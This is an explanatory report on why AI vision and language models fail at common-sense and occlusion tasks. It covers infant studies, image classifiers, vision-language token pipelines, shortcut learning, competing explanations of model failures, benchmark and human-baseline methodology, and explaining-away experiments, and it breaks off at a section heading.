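# Limits of Machine Perception and Common-Sense Reasoning, and What They Imply for AI Reliability

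## How machines recognise objects and answer everyday questions

Machine perception is a computer's extraction of information about the physical world from images, sound or other sensor data. Common sense is everyday knowledge of objects, people, space and time, and the ability to apply it unprompted. Many current AI systems need both, because a single model takes a photograph and a question and replies in ordinary language. Such models can prove theorems and write production code, but still miscount the things in a picture or misjudge what lies behind an object. Their reliability depends partly on why they make these mistakes, and understanding the proposed explanations requires some knowledge of how the models work and how researchers test them.

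In this section's example, a photograph shows a mug on a desk behind an open laptop. The screen hides the mug's left half, so only the handle, part of the rim and some of the curved side are visible. Almost anyone who glances at the photograph will say they see a mug.

### Partly hidden objects

The laptop blocking the view of the mug is an example of occlusion, in which one object hides part or all of another. Perceiving or inferring the whole mug from the visible part is called amodal completion. Nanay (2018), in *The Importance of Amodal Completion in Everyday Perception*, uses the example of a cat behind a picket fence and points out that every solid object also hides its own back, so part of the mug would be hidden even without the laptop. According to the review *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, people encounter many more partly hidden objects than fully visible ones, and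 the visible part is never enough to determine the whole shape, since infinitely many shapes would fit it. For example, the object behind the laptop could be half a mug, cut off where the screen begins.

*Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (Kellman and Spelke, 1983) describes several ways adults reach the ordinary answer. They continue visible edges along the simplest path. They recognise the object as a mug and draw on what they know about mugs. They use general physical knowledge, such as the fact that a loose piece of rim would need something to hold it up. They also take two visible parts to be connected if the parts move together. Nanay cites evidence that early visual areas of the brain begin completing shapes within 100 to 200 milliseconds, too soon for a considered judgement to have caused it.

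Kellman and Spelke wanted to know which of these abilities comes first. Four-month-olds cannot report what they see, but they look less and less at a familiar display and longer at a new one. Sixteen infants watched a rod slide back and forth behind a block that hid its middle, until their looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then removed the block and showed them an unbroken rod and two pieces with a gap between them. An infant who had perceived one rod should find the broken one new. Looking time rose by 32.2 seconds for the broken rod and by 0.6 seconds for the whole one. In a comparison group that had seen only the top piece move, looking time rose by about 8 seconds for each. The preference disappeared when the rod stood still, even though its visible ends matched in colour and lined up. A further experiment suggested that the infants perceived the still rod as continuing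 behind the block, but in no definite shape.

Later findings cast doubt on Kellman and Spelke's suggestion that an unlearned conception of what an object is might explain these results. Soska and Johnson (2008), in *Development of Three-Dimensional Object Completion in Infancy*, cite a study in which newborns took the moving rod for separate pieces. In their own experiment, infants watched a wedge pivot through 15 degrees, which never revealed its back, and then saw a solid version and a hollow shell rotate fully. Six-month-olds looked longer at the shell, as if they had expected a back, but four-month-olds showed no preference. Each age group had only twelve infants, but the pattern fits a gradual development over the first months of life. The review *The development of contour processing* also reports that infants unify an object more readily behind a narrow occluder than a wide one.

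Infants seem to perceive objects first through movement, which a photograph lacks. A system that works from the desk picture has to rely on shape and on knowledge of mugs, although matching shape and colour were not enough for four-month-olds.

### From picture to label

The simplest machine for recognising objects is an image classifier, a network that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. The best-known collection for training one is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a version with 1.2 million training images and 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to household objects.

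The network turns pixel values into one number per category through many layers of weighted sums. At the start the weights are arbitrary, and so are the numbers. For each training photograph, software compares the output with the label that people attached and shifts the weights slightly, so that the number for that label rises relative to the rest. After millions of such corrections the network can take a new photograph, and the category with the highest number is its answer. Nothing in the procedure specifies what a mug is for, or that it has a back. The weights pick up whatever patterns went along with the label, which may include the handle but also the desk around it. (A cue that gives right answers on familiar data but is not what the task is about is a shortcut.)

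The desk photograph also shows the weakness of giving each image one label. Both "mug" and "laptop" are correct, and neither label can record that the mug is half hidden. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images, the set on which researchers usually report accuracy. They found that a third of the images have several valid labels and that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. In many cases, the search query that had retrieved the picture determined its label. ImageNet's organisers had estimated in 2014 that 99.7% of the labels were right. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Volkov and colleagues revised some category definitions, but labels with that many errors cannot reliably show which of two systems with similar scores is better.

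### From picture to sentence

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Suppose someone gives it the desk photograph, which is 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, and asks what is behind the laptop. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models that anyone can download, in enough detail to trace how one of them would process the photograph.

First the software shrinks the picture to fit a limit on the number of visual tokens. A visual token is a list of numbers that stands for one patch of the image, and the language part of the model receives only these lists. In Gemma 4, the limit can be set to 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens. At the 280 setting, its resizing rule makes the desk photograph 912 by 672 pixels.

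The software then cuts this smaller picture into 2,394 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and passes them to the image encoder, the part of the model that turns each patch into a list of numbers. In the larger Gemma models, each list contains 1,152 numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook-style account, explains that an operation called self-attention updates each patch's list using the lists of the others, so the numbers for the mug's handle can also carry information about the laptop beside it.

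To save computation, Gemma 4 then pools each three-by-three block of patches into one token, which leaves 266 visual tokens for the desk picture. A visible piece of mug 200 pixels across in the original photograph is now about 45 pixels across, roughly the area of a single token. At the 1,120-token setting, it would get about four tokens. Other models compress more heavily. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline, used in the earlier Gemma 3, that averages 4,096 patches down to 256 tokens, with sixteen patches to each. Whether a thin handle or the exact line where screen meets mug survives compression depends on what the encoder has captured in the numbers for each patch.

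The language model then takes the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence and produces its answer one text token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each based on everything before it. Many models can also generate intermediate text before they answer, which is called test-time reasoning. More of this reasoning takes more computation.

Designs differ in how the parts learn to work together. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarises Qwen 2.5 VL, a Chinese model family whose encoder first learns by matching images with their captions. A second stage then trains all the components together on questions about pictures. Gemma 4's encoder stays fixed during the language model's main training. One Gemma 4 model has no encoder and uses a single matrix multiplication to convert squares of 48 by 48 pixels directly into tokens.

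None of these pipelines has a separate step for completing hidden objects. If a model treats the half-mug as a whole mug, that ability must come from weights trained for other purposes. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that developers score such models only on the text they predict, not on the visual tokens, so the language model is not directly trained to predict what an unseen part of a picture would look like.

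### Everyday knowledge

The language part of the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which for Gemma 4 includes web documents and computer code. Given "She pushed the laptop back and knocked over the mug, and the coffee ran", the training procedure adjusts the weights to make "across the desk" more probable and "up the wall" less probable. Over billions of passages, the weights come to encode regularities about liquids, desks and people that nobody wrote down as rules. A later stage of training, on instructions and good responses, teaches the model to answer questions.

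Text is an uneven source of common-sense knowledge because writers leave out what their readers take for granted. For example, many pages explain how to rescue a wet keyboard, but few mention that a mug still has a bottom when a laptop hides it.

A model may fail to use a fact it has learned when that fact matters, which is why "unprompted" belongs in the definition of common sense. The question "What happens if I push a laptop into a full mug of coffee?" already connects the laptop to the mug. But suppose someone sends the desk photograph and writes, "There's glare on my screen, so I'm going to slide the laptop back against the wall. Will that help?" A sensible reply would start with moving the mug. Because the message is about glare, the likely continuation is advice about lamps and screen angles, and the model has to bring up the mug by itself.

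Given this distinction, a wrong answer to the glare question does not show that the model lacks the fact about spills. To find that out, the tester also has to ask about spills directly. A right answer can mislead too, since a model that warns about spills whenever a mug is in the picture would pass. In a paired test, the tester guards against this by asking two nearly identical questions with different right answers, here one with the mug behind the laptop and one with the mug on a shelf across the room, and checking that the model's answer changes accordingly.

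### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A model's ability to recognise objects and answer everyday questions depends on its training data. Its training distribution is the kinds of examples in that data and how common each kind is relative to the others. An input that differs systematically from those examples is out of distribution.

*Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) notes that ImageNet scenes often contain a single isolated object, whereas ObjectNet, a collection built to reduce such biases, has several objects per picture and more variation in rotation and occlusion. A classifier trained on ImageNet is therefore more likely to have been trained on pictures of a mug alone on a white table than of one upside down, behind a laptop and among cables.

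A question can be new even when all its words are ordinary. "How do I get a coffee ring off my desk?" must have appeared online in hundreds of versions, but "My mug is glued by its base to the lid of my closed laptop, and it's full; what happens when I open the laptop?" has probably never appeared. The second question involves only ordinary facts, such as that lids tilt and liquids pour, but combines them in a new way.

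Whether an input is out of distribution depends on the data a model was trained on, and developers seldom describe that data in detail. Google DeepMind, for example, lists web documents, code, images and audio, with a cutoff of January 2025. Outsiders who call an input out of distribution for a commercial model are therefore usually making an informed guess.

### Scores and human baselines

Test scores are hard to interpret without knowing how they were calculated. The ImageNet challenge counted an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses, while most later work allows one. Guessing can also raise scores on multiple-choice tests. O-Bench, the occlusion test in *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), averages accuracy over five tasks, two with two answer options and three with four, so random guessing would score about 35%. The wording of a question can also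 reveal its answer. To measure this in *Bridging Perception and Language*, Watahiki, Doi and colleagues (2025) repeated their questions about hidden parts with a blank image in place of the picture.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats the same task. The usual measure, pass@1, is the share of questions answered correctly on a single attempt, while the stricter pass^k requires all k attempts to succeed. Burnell and colleagues also recommend private questions, since public ones may have appeared in a system's training data.

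Researchers often judge a machine's score by comparing it with a human baseline, the score people get on the same test under stated conditions. These baselines can rest on very few people. The one in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* came from two. The first practised on 500 images and then made errors on 5.1% of the test, many of them between closely related categories such as dog breeds. The second practised on 100 images and made errors on 12.0%, nearly half of them because the annotator did not think of the right category among the thousand available. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first machine result to beat the 5.1% figure, though machines had already beaten the second annotator's score the year before. The paper described its result as surpassing human-level performance but cautioned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision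 in general.

Viewing conditions can change measured human accuracy just as much. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed 24 people pictures of objects rotated into odd positions. With unlimited time, people chose the right name for 98.9% of the objects, taking about two seconds each. When the picture vanished after 40 or 150 milliseconds, accuracy fell substantially, and by more than it did for upright objects. Either result could be used as "human performance", depending on whether the comparison is with a brief glance or a longer look.

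The choice of questions can also bias the comparison. Watahiki and colleagues collected 101 responses online, mostly from people in their twenties, and discarded every question that fewer than half of the respondents got right. This is a reasonable way to remove faulty questions, but it also raises the human score. Liu and colleagues recruited three volunteers and gave each a different set of 500 questions, 100 per task. Because no two volunteers answered the same question, we cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from a hard question or a careless volunteer. Even if all three were equally accurate, 300 answers per task would leave a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points on a human accuracy near 90%.

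Recommended practice is much stricter. Burnell and colleagues propose a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) observes that including people of all ages and states of health would make "human level" easier to reach. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that a surprising number of tests claim to measure human-like performance without any human data, and its own checks with human participants cast doubt on some published answer keys. A lead of two or three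 points over a baseline of three volunteers is therefore weak evidence that a machine outperforms people, though a gap of thirty points would be hard to attribute to the choice of volunteers.

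## Three explanations of why capable models fail easy tasks

Researchers disagree about why a capable model can trail people by thirty points on an easy test. Some hold that models match patterns in their training data without a model of the world, meaning an internal representation of objects and events that would let them work out what happens when something moves, breaks or goes out of sight. Others think the failures will disappear with more data, more computation and better tools. A third group thinks that models often have the ability a task requires but use it inconsistently, and that many comparisons with people are unfair. These explanations overlap, and several findings fit more than one, but they lead to different expectations about how the next model will do.

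### Pattern matching without a model of the world

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus made much of this case in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They start by showing how much knowledge it takes to understand an easy sentence. If someone sticks a pin in a carrot, pulls the pin out and reports that "it had a hole", listeners know that the hole is in the carrot. The grammar allows "it" to mean either the pin or the carrot, and only knowledge of pins and carrots rules out the pin. Understanding pictures takes the same kind of knowledge. In a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen, the top of a chair on the far side of the table is recognisable only because it matches a chair on the near side. Viewers also assume that there is a table under the tablecloth and a hot-water knob behind the dish rack, although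 the photograph shows neither.

Software can often get by without such knowledge. German uses one verb for a person who is working and another for a device that is working, and in June 2015 Google Translate chose correctly between them for "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working". Davis and Marcus attribute this to word statistics, since the German words for "electrician" and "labouring" often appeared close together in the texts Google had collected. When they added that the electrician had come to fix the telephone and that the telephone was on the desk, Google Translate chose the wrong verb in both sentences, describing the electrician as functioning properly and the telephone as labouring. Google Translate has changed a lot since then, but critics still test newer systems in the same way. They take a task that a system does well, change something that should make no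 difference, and see whether the system still succeeds.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain how a system can come to rely on such proxies. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could each be used to sort these pictures correctly: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and location. The network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere.

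Training favours any rule that gives right answers on the training data, even if it isn't the rule people have in mind. The usual test set comes from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that works on one also works on the other. To tell which rule a network has learned, researchers need test data that differ systematically from the training data. For example, one network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scans, and used how common pneumonia was there in its predictions. Language models can use similar shortcuts. BERT scored above chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting the word "not".

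More data may not remove a shortcut that reflects a real pattern in the world. Cows usually stand on grass, so a larger collection of photographs will mostly add more cows on grass, and a network that relies on the grass will still fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise researchers never to credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain its results. They accept that networks can acquire such abilities and object only to inferring them from a test score.

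Psychologists have tried to find out which rules vision networks use. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments that change one property of an image at a time. In one set of experiments, people learned to identify simple figures made of connected lines, and a later study trained networks to do the same. Both were then tested on altered figures. In some, a line had moved from above its neighbour to below it, which changed few pixels but changed how the parts related to each other. In others, two lines had moved, which changed more pixels but kept every such relation intact. People often mistook a figure for the original when the relations were intact, but rarely when one had changed. The networks classified both versions as the original, even after training on such relations. According to *Severe testing of deep learning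 models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post that revisits this work, the networks seem to track the parts because these are enough for prediction during training, whereas people infer a structure that explains the classification.

Most of these networks were image classifiers, and much larger models now exist. Bowers and colleagues concede that the largest, such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images, do better on degraded pictures, but note that their errors still differ from people's. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), a reply to their article, Linsley and Serre report that the mismatch between the strategies of networks and people has worsened as networks have grown larger and more accurate. They recommend better training data and learning algorithms, so their finding counts against relying on scale alone, but not against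 learning from data. A strategy that differs from people's is not necessarily less reliable, but its errors may come where nobody expects them.

In *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, written around the start of 2025, Davis and Marcus extend the argument to language models. The models they discuss are now old. Later models no longer made the mistakes that the two had found in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but they made others. One answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth, and confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. OpenAI's o1 could write and run code for geometric calculations but often made very basic mistakes, which Davis and Marcus attribute to a lack of understanding of how objects interact in space. They argue that developers can fix any one example, but new examples keep appearing because nobody has found a robust solution.

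Davis and Marcus do not think a physics simulator like those in video games would solve the problem either. Simulation works well only when the task is prediction, an accurate physical model and accurate measurements are available, and a precise answer is useful. Someone moving a laptop on a crowded desk has no such measurements but still knows it could knock over a mug. Davis and Marcus want researchers to work directly on reasoning about things that interact in space and persist over time, including when information is incomplete.

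The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a related doubt about high scores in her newsletter essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*. A language model may answer by "approximate retrieval", adapting solutions to similar problems in its training data instead of working the answer out. This would work well for a question about coffee rings on desks but badly for one about a mug glued to the lid of a laptop.

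If this explanation is right, a model that passes a test should fail when someone changes the names, wording, background or layout but keeps the problem the same. Larger models that learn in the same way should still make mistakes, though different ones. Apparent support for this second prediction is easy to find, because anyone who tries enough questions will eventually find one that a model gets wrong. New examples show that failures still exist, but to measure how common they are, researchers need to choose the questions before anyone knows how the model will answer.

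### Failures as temporary gaps

Rich Sutton, a researcher known for his work on learning by trial and error, makes the best-known argument for expecting such failures to pass in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but most researchers have worked as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, building in what people know about the problem would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But over a slightly longer time than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and general methods that can use it overtake systems with built-in knowledge. For example, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, not on a human understanding of the game.

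Sutton concludes that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run. This conflicts directly with Davis and Marcus, who want researchers to work on reasoning about objects and space. Sutton argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about things like space and objects, because their complexity is endless. He would have them build in only the methods a system needs to discover that complexity for itself.

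On this explanation, models need no special component for common sense or for hidden objects. With enough text, images and practice, they would learn what happens to a mug when a laptop slides into it. Test-time reasoning and tools could instead help a model use what it has already learned. In the desk photograph example, a model that writes intermediate text could note that a mug stands behind the laptop before it advises anyone to push the laptop back. A tool could crop the photograph around the mug and re-encode the crop, which could give the mug most of the visual tokens instead of about one.

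The Winograd schema challenge exposed a gap that looked fundamental but did close. It is named after Terry Winograd, who in 1972 published the sentence "The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the council. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, which differ in a word or phrase that changes what a pronoun refers to. This makes it an early form of paired test. In their 2015 article, Davis and Marcus wrote that "no purely linguistic clue suffices" in this example, and argued that choosing correctly takes knowledge of how councils and demonstrators typically relate to violence.

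Language models later beat the challenge without anyone building in such knowledge. A model can replace "they" with "the council" or "the demonstrators" and compare how probable the two sentences are. After training on enough text, it tends to give the sensible version the higher probability. If the failures are temporary, we would expect them to end this way.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded instead that the field needed revised tests. When language models began to do suspiciously well on the challenge, researchers re-examined it and found more shortcuts than its designers had envisioned. Suppose, for example, that a pair reads "The dog chased the ball because it was hungry" and "The dog chased the ball because it was bouncing". Text about hunger mentions dogs far more often than balls, and text about bouncing mentions balls far more often than dogs, so a model could use word statistics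 alone to work out what "it" refers to in both sentences. A model could therefore score well on a test with many such pairs whether or not it had knowledge of the world.

The experimental evidence from vision is clearer. When an image shows the outline of a cat filled with the texture of elephant skin, people call it a cat, but most networks trained on ordinary photographs classify it as an elephant. A team led by Robert Geirhos trained networks on images in which texture did not indicate the category, and these networks classified by shape instead. Changing the training data removed a difference between people and networks that other researchers had considered crucial.

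A learned preference for shape may not carry over to new tasks, though. Bowers and colleagues describe networks that had been trained to prefer shape and then learned to classify unfamiliar figures. Each category of figure had both its own shape and a simpler cue, such as the colour of one segment. The networks relied on the simpler cue, even when the experimenters froze 49 of a network's 50 layers to preserve what it had learned about shape. People who learned the same categories relied strongly on shape. So better data can correct a known shortcut without making a network less likely to adopt another.

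Recent successes on hard problems help explain why many people expect the remaining gaps to close. They are only indirect evidence about easy tasks, though, because models can succeed at hard tasks and still fail easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about elementary failures, mentions a gold-medal performance in the finals of a world programming contest and AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, although they think people and organisations will adapt too slowly for society to change at the same pace.

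If the failures are temporary, each gap should narrow from one generation of models to the next, on newly written questions as well as on published ones, which may have entered the training data. This prediction has no deadline, so its supporters can say that any remaining gap has not closed yet. Researchers can test it by measuring the same kind of error in successive models and checking whether the rate keeps falling or levels off above the human rate.

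Sutton's argument also leaves open which general method will succeed. If language models stopped improving and another way of learning from experience replaced them, Sutton would still be right about AI research, even though Davis and Marcus would be right about language models.

### Ability without consistency

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" probably knows the past tense of "swim" and made a slip, whereas one who cannot follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Both have failed at a language task, and it takes further tests to tell the two causes apart.

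Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to make this distinction. Babies may drop their toys because they cannot control their hands well, not because they know nothing about falling. In puppet shows, they look longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests they expect unsupported objects to fall. In other cases, the ability really is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might only be because of their vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

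Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care, and gives examples of apparent differences that shrank when the test was made fairer. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change but a network mislabels it. One team put a model of the human retina in front of several networks to give them something like the limits of human vision. The alterations needed to make these networks call a cat a dog also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

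Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they can only choose from a fixed list of labels. In another experiment, people who also had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Bowers and colleagues reject this as evidence that people and networks process images similarly, and cite later experiments that found no such similarity.

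A fair comparison of people and networks sometimes requires testing them on different pictures. People can recognise an object from a small crop of a photograph until the crop shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply. One team found the same sharp drop in networks when it used the networks' own responses to choose the crops. Earlier tests had used crops from experiments on people. Networks' accuracy on those crops declined gradually, which led some researchers to infer that machines recognise objects in a fundamentally different way.

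Firestone also describes a difference between people and networks that such allowances did not remove. In a 2018 study, nine networks learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People learned one of these problems from six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone compares this to Nim's failure to learn grammar and concludes that those particular networks probably lacked the ability.

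Buckner (2019) argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that comparisons can also be unfair because critics often score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". For example, people identified objects in odd poses almost perfectly only when they had time to look.

Firestone and Buckner wrote about earlier networks, but the uneven abilities of today's language models raise the same issue. Kelly and colleagues describe a "jagged frontier", a term they credit to Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) and Karpathy (2024). It means that models can do some tasks of great technical complexity but fail at some that seem trivial. The term describes this pattern but doesn't explain it. A model that relied on shortcuts would also have a jagged frontier, because shortcuts work for some tasks and not for others.

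Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail easy tasks because they lack the ability or because they don't use it consistently. They argue that standard tests hide the difference by reporting accuracy on a single attempt, or whether any of several attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is above 99.99%, but the chance that all four succeed is about 81%. On the paper's own test, the five best models reached 100% on a lenient measure like the first and averaged 85.8% on a strict measure like the second.

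But an occasional success does not prove competence. On a question with two possible answers, a model that guesses at random will be right at least once in four attempts 94% of the time, and right all four times 6% of the time. Counting the mugs in a picture is harder to get right by luck because there are more possible answers. A model that counts them correctly in three attempts out of four probably has at least some of the relevant ability.

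Inconsistency can also be a symptom of a deeper fault. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), Song, Han and Goodman classify unstable success as its own type of failure, but they also find that failures rooted in a model's architecture and training often show up as instability. For example, models tend to stick to familiar patterns after the context has changed, which some of the studies they review trace to training on next-token prediction. A model with this tendency would pass when the familiar answer was right and fail when it was wrong, so its ability would look intermittent.

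Kapoor and colleagues see a different kind of unevenness, a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Their position supports the point that success on one kind of task is a poor guide to success on another. However, research is not an easy task, and the rejections do not show that the agents had the ability and failed to use it.

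The gap may exist because software can automatically check proofs and test programs during training, while it is much harder to check whether everyday advice was sensible. If so, everyday judgement may lag because models get less useful practice at it, not because it is beyond them. This would not explain the counting errors that Kelly and colleagues report in several models, though, since the number of mugs in a picture is easy to verify.

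If a model has an ability but uses it unreliably, it should answer the same question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. Reminding it of the relevant fact, allowing it more time or giving it a clearer view of the picture should correct many of its wrong answers. If it still fails every attempt with all this help, it more likely lacks the ability.

### Where the explanations disagree

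Researchers can distinguish between some of these explanations by changing a question's wording, names or background without changing the problem itself. If the model relied on a shortcut that the change removed, its accuracy should drop sharply and the errors should recur on repeated attempts. If it has the ability but uses it unreliably, it should make errors at similar rates on the original and altered versions. Researchers also need paired tests with different correct answers, because a model could pass all the altered versions by repeating one stock answer.

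The right fix also depends on whether the model lacks the necessary information or fails to use it. A model that advises someone to walk to a car wash may have learned that the car has to be there but not used that fact. With pictures, researchers can check whether the image encoder's output still records where the laptop ends and the mug begins. If it does, the fault lies in how the language part of the model uses that output, and further reasoning may help. If it doesn't, reasoning over the same image tokens can only support a guess from general knowledge of mugs, and the model would need more tokens or a better encoder to find the exact edge.

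When errors decline from one generation of models to the next, the cause of the decline helps distinguish between the explanations. If errors on new questions fell steadily with greater scale alone, that would be strong evidence against the claim that scale cannot cure them. If they fell only after developers added explicit representations of objects and space, that would support Davis and Marcus's position over Sutton's. Gains from extra reasoning or repeated attempts are harder to interpret. They suggest that some ability was already present, but people who consider the failures temporary also expect such gains.

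Different failures may have different explanations. Song and colleagues distinguish failures intrinsic to the architecture from limitations in particular domains and from unstable performance. A model that miscounts mugs because its encoder blurred them has a different problem from one that overlooks a fact it could have stated. For partly hidden objects, at least, experimenters can control how much of the object is visible and compare people and models on the same picture.

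## Recognising objects that are partly hidden

Covering part of an object removes information, so even a perfect observer would make more mistakes with a partly hidden mug on a desk than with a mug pictured alone. Researchers therefore need to estimate how much of a drop in accuracy was avoidable before treating it as evidence of a fault. They usually do this by testing people on the same pictures. They also check which cues a system uses, because a system can match people on one set of pictures and do much worse than them on another.

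### A covered handle and a missing handle

Suppose a handle is visible on 90% of unobstructed mugs and 5% of unobstructed bowls, and an object on the desk is equally likely to be a mug or a bowl. If the object is unobstructed and no handle is visible, it is probably a bowl. Only 10% of mugs would look like that, compared with 95% of bowls, so the chance that it is a mug falls from 50% to 10 / (10 + 95), or about 10%.

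Now suppose that a laptop covers the spot where the handle would be. No handle would show in either case, so its absence is no evidence at all, and the chance of a mug stays at 50%. (This assumes that people are no more likely to leave laptops in front of mugs than in front of bowls.)

The right conclusion depends on recognising that something is in the way. An observer who thinks the dark area beside the object is equally likely to be a laptop or background should expect to see no handle on 55% of mugs and 97.5% of bowls, which makes the chance of a mug about 36%. The visible piece of china is the same in all three cases.

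An image classifier has no separate step for this calculation. It adds up evidence for each label from the whole picture, so the lack of a visible handle may count against "mug" even when a laptop is blocking the view. The object in front can also add misleading evidence. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a cat in front of the object to be named. Parts of the network that respond to fur become active and distort its response to whatever is behind the cat.

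### Explaining away

In probability theory, "explaining away" means that finding one cause of an observation reduces the need to suppose others. In the desk photograph, the laptop accounts for the missing handle, so there is no need to suppose that the object is a bowl.

George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2025), in *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, use a small example to show how a network could do this. The example has three pixels in a row and three possible features. Feature A lights the left and middle pixels, feature C lights the middle and right ones, and feature B lights all three. Each feature is more likely to be absent than present. When all three pixels light up, the network first sends that evidence upwards, and all three features look likely. Each feature then sends a message back down, and the network divides each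 pixel's support among the features that could have lit it. Because B alone explains all three lit pixels, support for A and C falls, and the network settles on B.

Explaining away requires passing messages in both directions, whereas an ordinary classifier passes information only from the pixels towards the label. George and colleagues built the procedure into their model by hand and used it to propose what certain circuits in the brain might do. Because their paper is a theory of those circuits, it leaves open whether a network would learn from examples to explain things away.

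Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 23 network designs in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*. Each picture showed two items from four kinds (T-shirts, pullovers, bags and ankle boots), with the front item covering between 50% and 75% of the one behind. Some networks were feedforward, meaning that a picture passes through their layers once. Others were recurrent, meaning that they processed the picture over several time steps and fed their earlier activity into later steps. Most of the recurrent networks had to name the front item at one step and the back item at the next.

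Almost all of these networks named the back item more accurately when they had to name the front item first than when they had to name only the back item. Naming the back item first brought no similar gain for the front item, which was fully visible and had no hidden parts to account for. The improvement therefore did not come simply from having more to learn.

Kang and colleagues then replaced a network's internal state between its two steps with the state that a picture with the same back item but a different front item would have produced. Accuracy on the back item fell significantly, while accuracy on the front item hardly changed. The network had therefore been using information about the front item to identify the one behind it.

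Kang and colleagues found that a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers recognised partly hidden objects better than most of the recurrent networks and nearly as well as the best, although earlier researchers had concluded that recurrent networks have a considerable advantage. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of sequential processing steps, whether layers or time steps, and levelled off after about eight. Feedforward networks even showed the same order effect when the experimenters made them name the front object at an earlier layer than the back one. The benefit came from identifying the front object first, and recurrence is only one convenient way to arrange that.

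People are harder to test because nobody can stop them from noticing the front item. Kang and colleagues instead showed people a single item before each two-item picture and asked them to name only the item at the back. People were right 76.5% of the time and took 0.935 seconds on average when the preview matched the front item, compared with 72.5% and 0.974 seconds when it was a random item. Only 41 of 182 online participants passed the quality checks, but the difference appeared at low, medium and high levels of occlusion. It fits explaining away, although the preview could also help simply by showing people which item to ignore.

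A similar test would be easy to run on a vision-language model, which produces its answer one piece at a time. A tester could ask the model to name the laptop first and then the object behind it, and compare its accuracy with when it is asked only about the hidden object. If naming the laptop first improved accuracy, that would suggest that the model could use information about the occluder but did not always do so unprompted.

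### How far classifiers trail people

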